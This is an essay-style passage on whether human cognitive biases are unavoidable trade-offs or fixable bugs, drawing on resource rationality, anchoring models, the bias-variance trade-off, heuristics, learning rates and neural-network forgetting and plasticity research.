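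Training could also make people slower. The games encouraged players to reconsider their first answers, which takes time, but Morewedge and colleagues compare only how biased people were and how well they could recognize biases. If trained people took twice as long over every decision, they would have given up speed for accuracy, as the trade-off view predicts. For people who stop believing a conspiracy theory, the likely loss is social, so a follow-up study would have to ask whether they had fallen out with friends who still believed it.

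Correcting a bias could do harm if the bias offsets another weakness. Morewedge and colleagues cite some evidence that smokers overestimate how dangerous smoking is, so correcting them might lead them to smoke more. The exaggerated fear helps make up for weak self-control, and a smoker who lost only the fear could be worse off. With more self-control, she could judge the danger accurately and still quit.

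## Whether limited computation and data make bias unavoidable

An hour of training reduces bias in most people but doesn't eliminate it. Some of the remaining bias may come from limits on thinking time and evidence, which training can't remove. Either limit could cause errors in any mind, including a designed one.

More computing power would relieve a shortage of computation but not a shortage of data. Suppose a detective has to name a suspect by noon and has ten boxes of witness statements that she hasn't read. Ten more readers would help her. They wouldn't help a colleague who has already studied all the evidence in his case, a single blurred footprint, because he needs more evidence.

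### Counting the cost of thinking

*Resource rationality* is a theory about the unread boxes. It means making the best use of limited computation, counting the cost of thinking as well as the cost of error. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, express it as a choice among the set $H$ of mental methods that a brain can carry out. In simplified form, the best method is

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(E[u(\text{result})\mid h]-E[\text{cost}(h)]\Big)$$

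where $u(\text{result})$ is how good the resulting judgement or decision is, and the cost covers time and attention that the person could have spent on something else. Standard expected utility theory leaves out this cost, so it tells people to go on thinking for as long as that improves the decision at all.

Nobody could apply the formula before every decision, since that would often take more thought than the decision itself. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people can usually rely on simple rules they already have from evolution, childhood development and learning. Because these processes have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths don't expect the rules to be perfect.

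*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses the same idea to explain why people's errors disappoint psychologists, while their ability to solve a huge range of problems with very little computation inspires computer scientists. Limited resources force people to use shortcuts that sometimes fail, but have also made them very good at deciding where to put their effort.

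The theory may explain a habit called *probability matching*. Suppose a light comes on at the left 70% of the time and at the right 30%, and people have to guess where it will appear next. They should always guess left, which would make them correct 70% of the time. Instead they tend to guess left about 70% of the time, which makes them correct only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time.

People would behave like this if they imagined a single outcome each time and guessed that one. According to Lieder and Griffiths, Vul and colleagues calculated in 2014 that one imagined outcome is enough when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining, because a faster player can make more choices. When more money is at stake, it's worth imagining more outcomes, and people do move towards always choosing the better option. But it's less clear why someone who has watched the light all afternoon should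 need to imagine anything, since remembering "left" would be quicker and more accurate.

### Why a thinker stops early

Researchers have worked out the theory in most detail for anchoring. In the classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number it stopped on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had stopped on a high number, even though the number was obviously irrelevant.

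*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) argues that adjusting too little from an initial guess may be a sensible way to save time. For example, someone estimating the temperature at which water boils on Mount Everest might start from 212°F, which she remembers as the boiling point at sea level. In the model, she repeatedly considers a small random change to her estimate. She adopts the new figure if it seems more probable than the old one, and adopts it half the time if it seems half as probable. Statisticians call this procedure the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, and after enough steps her starting point no longer matters.

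Each step takes the same amount of time, but the early ones do more good. A simplified version of the model shows what follows. Let $b$ be the error in her first guess and $r$ the share of the error that remains after each adjustment. Let $c$ be the cost of an adjustment, in the same units as the error. After $t$ adjustments, the total cost is

$$C(t)=b\,r^t+c\,t$$

She should stop when the next bit of thinking would cost as much as it saves, which is where the derivative is zero:

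$$-b\,r^t\ln(1/r)+c=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad b\,r^t=\frac{c}{\ln(1/r)}$$

The left side of the last equation is the error that remains when she stops. It is above zero whenever thinking costs anything. (If her first guess was already closer than this, she shouldn't adjust it at all.)

With $b=100$, $r=0.8$ and $c=1$, she stops after about 14 adjustments with an error of about 4.5, because another adjustment would remove only about 0.9 units of error, which is less than $c$. If $c$ were 0.1, she would make about 24 adjustments and finish with an error of about 0.45. Reducing $c$ to a tenth of its value therefore removes nine-tenths of the remaining bias and takes only ten more adjustments.

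A machine could therefore have much less of this bias than a person. If each adjustment took a millionth of the time, the remaining error would be a million times smaller, too small to notice. In a brain that can't think faster, the bias would still be a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

The simplified formula implies that the remaining error doesn't depend on the first guess, but in experiments the bias grows as the anchor gets further from the truth, at least until the anchor becomes absurd. The formula assumes that she knows how wrong her first guess was, in which case she would hardly need to estimate anything. Lieder's model instead fixes the number of adjustments beforehand to suit the questions she usually faces. Fourteen adjustments would then leave about 4.4% of the original error, or 2.2 units if she started 50 away and 8.8 if she started 200 away.

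The model also explains why people stop adjusting better than it explains why they start where they do. In ordinary conversation, a number in a question is often a clue to the answer, so it makes sense to start from it, but this is a poor reason to start from a number that a wheel of fortune has just produced. A designed mind that kept track of where its numbers came from could ignore the wheel and choose a better starting point. For some questions, it would not need a starting point at all. People who have to multiply the numbers from 1 to 8 quickly sometimes multiply the first few and adjust upwards, but a calculator can compute the answer, 40,320, directly.

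### Predicting a late bus

If people stop adjusting their estimates because thinking takes time and effort, they should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with a game about late buses. People recruited online studied a timetable and ten previous departures, then predicted when a passenger's bus would leave. They could earn up to 100 points for each prediction, worth about a cent in the first experiment. They lost 30 points for every second they took in some rounds, and 10 points for every unit of error in some rounds.

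In the first experiment, people chose their own starting points, which the researchers had to infer from the pattern of errors. In the second, people first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a particular time, which gave them an anchor. They predicted an average delay of about 12 minutes with a late anchor and 10 with an early one. The table shows how far people moved from the estimated anchor towards the actual departure time. The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the rules, which left 24 in the first experiment and 43 in the second.

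| Rules | Own anchor | Given anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |

Every difference is in the predicted direction, but some are unsurprising, since people who lose nothing by being wrong have no reason to try. The rounds that penalized errors are a better test, because people then had to balance accuracy against time. In those rounds, charging for time reduced people's adjustments by 15 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

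If time had really been free, the theory would predict complete adjustment, but people moved only 58% or 44% of the way. This shortfall is only weak evidence against the theory. Online workers may have wanted to finish and move on to other paid work, in which case their time was not free. The buses also left at partly random times, so even a perfect forecaster would have guessed too late for the earliest buses and too early for the latest, and on this measure would seem to have adjusted too little. The differences between rounds are therefore more informative than the percentages. But the experiment used only two prices for time, so Lieder and colleagues could not tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or just switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

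Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Lieder reports that time pressure, distraction and alcohol all make people adjust less, as the model predicts. Offering money for accuracy makes people adjust more from anchors they came up with themselves, but it has often failed to do so when the experimenter supplied the anchor. Experiments in 2010 suggested that this is because trying harder helps only if people know whether to adjust up or down. But *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that people who had just been woken in the night were no more prone to anchoring, although they should have been thinking less well.

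Individual differences don't settle whether bias is unavoidable either. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019) found that intelligence had little to do with how susceptible people were to anchoring overall, but that among more reflective people, the more intelligent were substantially less susceptible. This would make sense if mental capacity helps only those who use it.

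Some anchoring may not involve adjustment. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard experiment, and others in which anchors influenced people who were not aware of having seen them. One rival explanation is that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. A high number might make people think of reasons why the answer is high, and more thinking could supply more of those reasons. If so, more computation would not necessarily reduce this part of the bias.

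### Problems that outgrow any computer

In the anchoring model, a little extra thought removes a lot of error, but in other problems it helps much less. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (2012), which introduced an early version of the model, starts from the fact that exact Bayesian inference is intractable "in all but the simplest models". *Intractable* means the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it.

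Suppose a doctor wants to consider 100 facts about a patient, each either true or false. These facts have $2^{100}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{30}$. A computer that checked a billion billion combinations every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more facts in the same time, because each extra fact doubles the number of combinations.

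Programs can often avoid checking every combination. For example, if each fact bears directly on only a few others, a program may be able to handle them in small groups. But no known method is fast for every problem, and finding one would be very surprising.

Suppose an enormous sudoku has exactly one solution, and someone fills in the empty squares at random. Given that the result breaks no rules, the probability that the top left square contains a 5 must be 0 or 1, because there is only one solution. A method that could quickly find every probability like this could solve the puzzle one square at a time. Nobody has found a method that quickly solves every such puzzle, however large, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

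Finding even an approximate probability for this puzzle must be as hard as solving the puzzle, because an answer that might be wrong by 0.4 would still show whether the true probability was 0 or 1. The obvious way to approximate a probability is to try many random cases and count, but random fillings of a huge grid would almost never obey the rules, leaving nothing to count.

Most everyday questions are easier than this, and people and computers often approximate the answers well. But a mind that faces all kinds of questions, however fast it is, will meet some that it can't answer reliably in the time it has.

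Limited computation guarantees that a designed mind will make some errors, but its design affects which ones. They need not be the errors humans make, or even all lean in the same direction. For example, a machine that makes an estimate by adjusting from a number in the question will end up too close to that number if it stops early. Another machine could start from several numbers that are far apart and average the results, which might cancel out much of the bias.

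The same shortage of computation can also look like stubbornness in one task and suggestibility in another. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model that revises its beliefs by drawing random samples and may stop after only a few. When it starts from its own last prediction, it tends to repeat that prediction. When someone else gives it a starting number, it stays too close to that number. Machines may also have biases with no close human parallel, and the order of the options in a question can change a language model's answer.

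### When there isn't enough evidence

A mind can't make up for missing evidence by thinking more. When data are scarce, a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one.

"Biased" has a narrower meaning here. Statisticians call a method of estimation biased if, over many repetitions with fresh data, its average answer would differ from the truth. Variance measures how much its answers would differ from one repetition to the next. When someone uses an estimate to predict a new observation, the average squared error is

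$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

where noise is the variation in the new observation itself, which no method can remove.

Suppose a fertilizer makes plants grow 1 centimetre taller on average, with a variance of 4 between plants. A gardener tries it on a few plants. She could report the average of her results, which has no bias. Or she could halve that average because she suspects that most new fertilizers do very little. The table leaves out the noise from variation between plants, which would add 4 to every total if she were predicting the effect on one more plant.

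| Plants tested | Estimate | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Average | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Half the average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 400 | Average | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 400 | Half the average | 0.25 | 0.0025 | about 0.25 |

Halving the average halves the expected error if she has tested four plants, but makes it about 25 times larger if she has tested 400. Halving helps as long as she has tested fewer than 12.

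She doesn't have to choose between halving the average and leaving it alone. If she multiplies it by $k$, the error without the noise is

$$(1-k)^2+\frac{4k^2}{n}$$

which is lowest when $k=n/(n+4)$. That is 0.5 for four plants and about 0.99 for 400. The best estimate is slightly biased however many plants she tests, but the bias shrinks towards zero as the evidence accumulates. If she went on halving her results after 400 plants, she would be keeping a habit that had stopped being useful.

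Her suspicion also has to be roughly right. If the fertilizer actually added 5 centimetres, halving the average of four plants would raise the error from 1 to 6.5.

Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion. If the gardener knew that the effects of new fertilizers follow a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1, then by the theorem she should multiply her average by exactly $n/(n+4)$. Her estimate would be biased in the statistician's sense, but it would be the right one to make under probability theory. Calling her irrational for not taking four plants at face value applies the wrong standard. A supercomputer given the same assumptions and data should produce the same estimate.

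### Is it better to ignore information?

Gigerenzer and Brighton use the trade-off between bias and variance to defend the simple rules they call fast and frugal heuristics. They argue that using less information, computation and time can make people more accurate, as well as saving effort.

One such rule is *take-the-best*. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities has more people. She might know whether each city has a university, a leading football team or an intercity train stop, and whether it is a state capital. With take-the-best, she checks these clues from most to least reliable, stops at the first one that favours one city, and chooses that city. If she thinks being a capital is the most reliable clue, and only one of the cities is a capital, she chooses it and ignores the other clues. *Tallying* is an even simpler rule, in which she counts the clues in favour of each city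 and picks the one with more.

A more complicated method, such as linear regression, uses the data to estimate a weight for every clue. It will fit the cities it learned from more closely than a simpler method would, but with only a few cities to learn from, some of the weights will reflect accidents that won't recur in other cities. A blog summary, *Gigerenzer and Brighton* (2012), describes the same danger in fitting a curve to data. A curve with many adjustable parts can fit random noise along with the pattern.

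In lecture slides, Gigerenzer (2008) uses the temperature in London to illustrate that "more is better" in fitting but "less is more" in prediction. His other examples are city populations, professors' salaries and farmland rent in Minnesota. He and Brighton conclude that a biased mind can handle uncertainty "more efficiently and robustly than an unbiased mind" that relies on more demanding general-purpose methods.

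That conclusion is about how well the rules work, not whether people use them. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that most people use them.

There is also a better alternative to the unbiased mind. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2017) compares heuristics with a range of Bayesian methods. A *prior* is what a reasoner believes before seeing the data, and a stronger prior takes more data to change. In *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference*, they prove that their Bayesian models turn into take-the-best and tallying as the priors become more extreme. Roughly, someone certain in advance that every clue was equally informative would have no use for data about how to weight the clues, so she would just count them.

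Methods with moderately strong priors fall between the heuristics and ordinary regression. They use all the data but give it less weight than regression does. Parpart and colleagues found that these intermediate methods did better than either extreme in all of their simulations. The gardener's four plants show how this can happen. Her expected squared error is 1 whether she ignores her data and guesses that the fertilizer does nothing or trusts the data completely. If she halves the effect she estimates from the data, the expected squared error is 0.5.

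So simple rules predict well because their built-in assumptions happen to suit the problem, not because ignoring information is good in itself. A designed mind with enough computing power could make the same assumptions and use the rest of the information too. It would still be biased in the statistician's sense, because the intermediate methods are, but it would have no reason to ignore any of the information. For a person choosing between two cities in a few seconds, take-the-best may still be worth the small loss of accuracy.

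People may also simplify their data because they can't process all of it. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched the parts of a system switch on at different times and worked out which parts affected which. A model that used only simple counts matched their judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models did. The model is still approximately Bayesian, so someone who reasons by counting may be using a version of probability theory that is simple enough to do mentally.

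### Could any behaviour be called rational?

Resource rationality is open to the same objection as other trade-off explanations, because its supporters could choose a suitable cost after seeing how people behave. The anchoring formula makes this easy, since for any error there is a cost that fits. If people stop with an error of 20, a researcher can say that the cost of each adjustment was $20\times\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 4.5. If they stop with an error of 40, the researcher can say that the cost was twice as high.

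The standard procedure is open to this objection. Lieder and Griffiths tell researchers to specify the problem, guess what resources the mind has, find the best method, and compare it with how people behave. If the two don't match, researchers should revise their assumptions about the problem or the resources and try again. But they also say that researchers should base these assumptions on evidence, and may stop revising them once they are realistic, even if people still don't behave as predicted. They present the theory as a tool for building models and write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are".

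In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) replies that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slip from recommending resource-rational analysis as a tool to claiming that people are resource-rational. He wants the two kept completely separate. The distinction matters for the trade-off view, which depends on the claim about people. A researcher can learn a lot by asking what an ideal mind with human limits would do, even if it turns out that people could do better.

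Researchers can test the claim if they fix the costs first. They could estimate $c$ from one experiment, double the cost of time in another, and see whether the error doubles, as the simplified formula predicts. The bus game was a partial test, because the experimenters set the costs themselves but predicted only which way people's behaviour would change.

People sometimes fall short of the optimum that researchers calculate. In simple visual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, they collect too much evidence before deciding, although psychologists usually complain that people think too little. In a planning task, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and their choices matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. These results also depend on assumptions about how to weigh time and effort, but they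 show that the theory can fail a test. They also suggest that people are fairly efficient, but less efficient than a brain could be.

Even a perfect score would not show that a machine with different resources needs the same biases.

### Which biases should shrink

More computation should reduce biases that come from stopping reasoning too early, and more relevant data should reduce biases that come from relying on prior expectations. Neither will necessarily reduce a bias that has another cause.

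| Source of the bias | With more computation | With more data |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an adjustment early, as in anchoring | Shrinks quickly | May shrink, if the data provide a better starting point |
| Leaving out relevant facts to save effort | Should disappear where including them is cheap | Shrinks only if the missing facts were unavailable |
| Imagining too few outcomes, as in probability matching | Shrinks | Little change |
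| Relying on expectations when evidence is thin | No change | Shrinks, if the data bear on the question |
| Approximating a problem too large to solve | Shrinks on some problems, but others remain out of reach | No general change |
| Believing what is useful or persuasive | No reason to shrink | No reason to shrink |

Base-rate neglect may belong in the second row. Lieder and Griffiths report that the economist Xavier Gabaix predicted it, along with overconfidence, from a model in which people attend only to the facts that seem most worth the effort. If this explanation is right, the same neglect would be a bug in a computer. But the computer would still need the base rate, which may still be unknown for a new disease.

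If the evolutionary explanations of self-serving belief and one-sided argument are right, both belong in the last row. Extra computation and data might only help a mind defend the conclusion it already favours.

The fourth row is the hardest to escape, because data accumulate slowly on some subjects. A machine can't rerun a financial crisis or a pandemic as it can a game of chess. If something has happened only twice, the machine has only two cases to learn from, however much computing power it has. It will have to rely on its expectations about similar events, so its judgement will depend heavily on whether they are right.

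## Whether a good learner must resist change

A mind that has to learn from slowly accumulating evidence must also cope with a world that may change in the meantime. The more strongly it reacts to each new observation, the sooner it will notice real changes, but the more often it will be misled by chance variation.

### How fast to learn

One simple way to learn a quantity is to keep an estimate $V$ and move it a fixed fraction $a$ of the way towards each new observation $x$:

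$$V \leftarrow V + a\,(x-V)$$

The fraction $a$ is called the *learning rate*. A commuter who expects a 40-minute drive and takes 50 minutes one morning would raise her estimate to 41 minutes with a learning rate of 0.1, or to 45 with a rate of 0.5.

Even if the true average never changes, her estimate keeps moving because the traffic varies. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the drive and $v$ the variance of her estimate. Each update keeps $(1-a)^2$ of the variance already in the estimate and adds $a^2\sigma^2$, so in the long run

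$$v=(1-a)^2v+a^2\sigma^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v=\frac{a}{2-a}\,\sigma^2$$

Now roadworks make every drive 20 minutes longer. After $t$ drives, her estimate still leaves out a fraction $(1-a)^t$ of the increase. The table is based on an assumed standard deviation of 10 minutes in normal drive times.

| Learning rate | Variance of her estimate, as a share of the drive's variance | Typical error before the roadworks | Drives needed to absorb 90% of the change |
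|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 2.3 minutes | 22 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 4.2 minutes | 7 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5.8 minutes | 4 |

The best rate depends on how often the world changes. If it never changes, every drive is equally informative and she should take a plain average, using a rate of $1/n$ for the $n$th drive. The hundredth drive then moves her estimate only 1% of the way towards the new figure. She is right to be this rigid while the road stays the same. But if the roadworks begin after 100 drives and she keeps averaging, she will need another 900 drives to absorb 90% of the change.

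If the true average drifts a little each day, by random steps with variance $q$, the best long-run rate satisfies

$$\frac{a^2}{1-a}=\frac{q}{\sigma^2}$$

A learning rate of 0.1 is best when $q$ is $\sigma^2/90$, and a rate of 0.5 is best when $q$ is $\sigma^2/2$. In a drifting world, the best learner's rate never falls to zero.

The commuter could do better than any fixed rate by keeping one estimate that updates slowly and another that updates quickly, and trusting the quick one when the two disagree for several days. She could also look for a sign announcing the roadworks. But with only one slow morning to go on, neither she nor a supercomputer could tell whether it was an accident or the first day of a lasting change. Some resistance to change is therefore a trade-off for machines as well as people.

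### Do people learn at the right speed?

In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues tested whether people change their learning rate when the world becomes less stable. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct each time. In the stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time for 120 rounds. In the volatile phase, the more likely colour was correct 80% of the time but switched every 30 or 40 rounds. Half the people started with the volatile phase.

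People learned faster in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. Behrens and colleagues compared them with a program that used Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely each colour was and how quickly the odds were changing. The program's average learning rates were within one standard error of the human ones. It also predicted people's choices better than models with a learning rate fitted to each person, although nobody had fitted its learning rate to their behaviour.

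In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, average learning rates also rose with volatility, from 0.39 with none to 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high. People can even learn from wins and losses at different speeds. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, they learned faster from whichever was more volatile.

But *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* found no such adjustment, possibly because its participants faced several conditions at once, while earlier experiments kept the stable and unstable phases separate. People may therefore choose a suitable learning rate only when they can tell what kind of situation they are in. A manager who has spent twenty years in a stable industry could be too slow to react when she moves to a volatile one, even if her learning rate was ideal for her old job.

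### Learning more from being right

A learning rate can also depend on whether a result supports the learner's choice. *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) simulated learners who repeatedly chose between two slot machines and saw what both would have paid. A result was confirming if the chosen machine paid out or the other one didn't. The learners used a rate $\alpha_C$ for confirming results and $\alpha_D$ for disconfirming ones, and had a confirmation bias if $\alpha_C$ was larger.

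People seem to learn like this. Lefebvre and colleagues cite an experiment that estimated people's average learning rates at about 0.15 for confirming results and 0.05 for disconfirming ones. A review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, reports that learning rates generally show a similar asymmetry across situations and species. However, the asymmetry might appear just because people tend to repeat their choices, whatever they have learned. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* describes models designed to separate the two explanations.

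Surprisingly, biased learners often won more than unbiased ones. If the learners always chose the machine they thought was better, an unbiased average earned the most, but only by about 0.2%. When random noise affected their choices, the best biased learners earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more than the unbiased average at three increasing levels of noise. With very heavy noise, all the learners chose almost at random and the advantage disappeared.

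A biased learner benefits because it exaggerates the difference between the machines. Suppose one machine pays out 65% of the time and another 35%. The table shows the estimates around which each learner settles, according to the paper's equations, if it nearly always chooses the machine it prefers.

| $\alpha_C$ and $\alpha_D$ | Estimates if it prefers the better machine | Estimates if it prefers the worse machine |
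|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.25 | Better 65%, worse 35% | None, because it soon changes its preference |
| 0.35 and 0.15 | Better 81%, worse 19% | Better 44%, worse 56% |
| 0.45 and 0.05 | Better 94%, worse 6% | Better 17%, worse 83% |

The moderately biased learner gets both payout rates wrong, but its estimates are 62 percentage points apart instead of 30. Random noise at the moment of choice is therefore less likely to make it pick the worse machine, so it makes more money.

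The last column shows the danger. A learner can settle into a false preference if the ratio $\alpha_C/\alpha_D$ is above

$$b_{\text{crit}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_+(1-p_-)}{p_-(1-p_+)}}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the payout rates of the better and worse machines. Here the critical ratio is about 1.86. The moderately biased learner has a ratio of 2.33, so it can get stuck, but its two false estimates are close together and a few lucky results will correct it. The strongly biased learner has a ratio of 9. It can watch the better machine pay out nearly twice as often as the worse one and still prefer the worse one for hundreds of rounds.

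The benefit is smaller when payout rates change, as *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* notes. If learners see only the result of the machine they choose, putting more weight on good results helps when both machines rarely pay out but hurts when both often do. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* found that a moderate bias can also help simulated groups of learners.

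The bias would be much harder to justify in a machine. Lefebvre and colleagues point out that an unbiased learner with less noise could do just as well as a biased learner with more noise. A computer can compare 0.65 with 0.35 without making random mistakes. If noise did affect its choices, it could keep accurate estimates and magnify the difference between them only when choosing. This kind of confirmation bias is therefore a bug in such a computer, though it may be a trade-off in a noisy brain.

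### Why new lessons damage old ones

The commuter learns only one number, but a network that learns thousands of things has a further problem, because learning one thing can change what it has learned about another. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg called this the *stability-plasticity dilemma*, in which a learner has to be open to new information without losing what it already knows.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how badly a neural network could fail at this. They taught a network 17 sums that involved adding 1, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on 17 sums that involved adding 2. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appeared in both sets, got much worse at first.

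They also gave a network a memory test that psychologists had used with people in 1959. People learned one list of word pairs, then a second list with the same first words but different partners. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people remembered about half of the first list, while the network remembered almost none of it. Researchers call this abrupt loss *catastrophic forgetting*.

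It happens because a network stores what it knows in the strengths of its connections, called *weights*, and uses the same weights for many different things. A network with only two weights can show the problem. It multiplies each part of an input by the corresponding weight and adds the results:

1. The network learns to answer 1 to the input (1, 0). Its weights are now (1, 0).
2. It receives a new input, (0.6, 0.8), and answers 0.6, because the new input resembles the old one.
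3. The right answer is 0, so the standard training method corrects the weights to (0.64, −0.48).
4. The network now answers the new input correctly, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

The overlap between the inputs caused the damage in step 4, but it also produced the guess in step 2. That guess was wrong, but it would have been useful if similar inputs had needed similar answers. A table that stored each answer separately would keep them all intact, but it would have no answer for a new input. Shared weights can produce both generalization to new cases and damage to old knowledge.

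The network didn't have to forget, though, because the weights (1, −0.75) give the right answer to both inputs, and the network would approach them if its training alternated between the two. McCloskey and Cohen also found that their network could learn both lists of pairs if it was trained on them together. This kind of forgetting therefore results from learning things one after another, and a learner can avoid much of it by reviewing old lessons. But it must store or recreate those lessons, and reviewing them takes time it could have used to learn something new. If memory and time are plentiful, catastrophic forgetting is close to being a bug.

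### Two ways to protect old knowledge

The human brain may solve the problem with two kinds of memory. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records particular events, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns general patterns. The hippocampus later replays its recent memories, so the neocortex can learn from them a little at a time, mixed in with older ones.

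The fast memory would store a new colleague's name after one meeting. The slow memory would learn what colleagues are generally like over hundreds of meetings, and one unusual person would not change it much. In terms of the commuter's rule, the brain would use a high learning rate for the fast memory and a low one for the slow memory. This might explain why people with damage to the hippocampus often struggle to remember new events but still know much of what they learned long ago.

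This arrangement reduces the conflict between plasticity and stability, but the brain has to maintain two systems and spend time on replay. Until replay is complete, a person may remember a surprising fact without applying it to anything else she knows. For example, she may remember that a friend has moved to Leeds but still invite him to lunch in London.

Engineers have also tried protecting the weights directly. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced a method called *elastic weight consolidation*. When a network that has learned task A starts on task B, the method trains it to minimize

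$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the network's error on the new task, $\theta_i$ is one of its weights, and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is that weight's value after task A. The number $F_i$ estimates how much the network's answers on task A would change if that weight changed, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. The weights behave as though springs held them near their old values, with the stiffest springs on the weights that matter most for task A.

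If the error on the new task is $\tfrac12(\theta_i-m)^2$, so that the task alone would move the weight to $m$, the weight moves a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda F_i}$$

of the way there. With $\lambda F_i=1/9$, it moves 90% of the way, and with $\lambda F_i=9$, it moves 10%. With $\lambda F_i=99$, it moves 1%, just as the commuter's average did on the hundredth drive. So the method makes the network rigid where the old task depends on a weight and leaves it flexible elsewhere.

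This is better than one learning rate for the whole network, but it can't create spare capacity. If engineers add a new set of springs after every task, fewer and fewer weights will be free to change, so a network that never forgets anything may eventually have trouble learning.

### When a network stops learning

A network can become worse at learning new tasks even when it doesn't need to remember old ones. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a series of 2,000 tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart from 600 pictures of each. The researchers then tested it on 200 new pictures from the same task. They never tested it on earlier tasks, so forgetting those could not directly lower its score.

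One network got 89% of the test pictures right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th. By then it did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted features of the picture. Across many network designs and training settings, performance often improved at first, as if the network were learning how to learn, and then fell substantially. Researchers call this decline *loss of plasticity*.

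Earlier studies had already found that a network's early training could make later learning harder. In the early 2000s, psychologists added new examples to a network's training set partway through and found that it learned them less well than the original ones, even with the same amount of practice. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams later found that a network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it could end up performing much worse than one trained on the whole dataset from the start.

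Dohare and colleagues found that keeping the weights small, by penalizing large ones, greatly reduced the loss of the ability to learn, especially when they also added small random changes to the weights. Two popular training techniques, Adam and dropout, made the loss worse. Their own method, *continual backpropagation*, gives new random weights to a small fraction of the network's least useful parts as training goes on. Networks trained this way seemed able to keep learning indefinitely. These results suggest that ordinary training gradually uses up the variety of small random weights that a new network starts with.

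The same group reached similar conclusions in Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, where they also tested systems that learn by trial and error. Most networks in use avoid the problem because their makers stop changing the weights after training, but this also means the networks don't learn from anything that happens afterwards.

Not every learner loses plasticity. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that linear networks with many layers do not. However, these networks can represent only linear relationships, so they can't learn everything an ordinary network can. The paper suggests that a good design needs enough linearity to keep learning and enough nonlinearity to learn complicated relationships.

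Continual backpropagation is better evidence that the loss is a bug, because it keeps the ordinary network and changes only how it learns. But replacing little-used parts might also erase knowledge that is rarely needed. Someone who hasn't spoken Portuguese for ten years may still want to keep it. The ImageNet tests can't detect this kind of forgetting, because each one covers only the latest task. Researchers would have to test both learning of new tasks and performance on old ones, using networks of the same size trained for the same amount of time.

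### Does this explain bias or only slow learning?

Slow learning can look like bias. A commuter with a learning rate of 0.1 will underestimate her drive time for weeks after roadworks begin. Her errors are all in the same direction, so she is biased when judged by accuracy, even if no better learning rule was available before the change. Slow learning could explain some human habits, such as relying on an outdated opinion of a friend. But it would explain only errors that reflect past conditions and shrink as new evidence arrives.

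Many of the best-known biases do not fit that pattern. Someone who ignores the base rate in the disease problem gives too little weight to what he already knew, which is the opposite of the error a commuter makes when his learning rate is too low. A gambler who expects black after a run of red isn't being slow to adapt to a lasting change, because he has seen none. Self-serving beliefs can be hard to change, but stability doesn't explain why they flatter the person who holds them.

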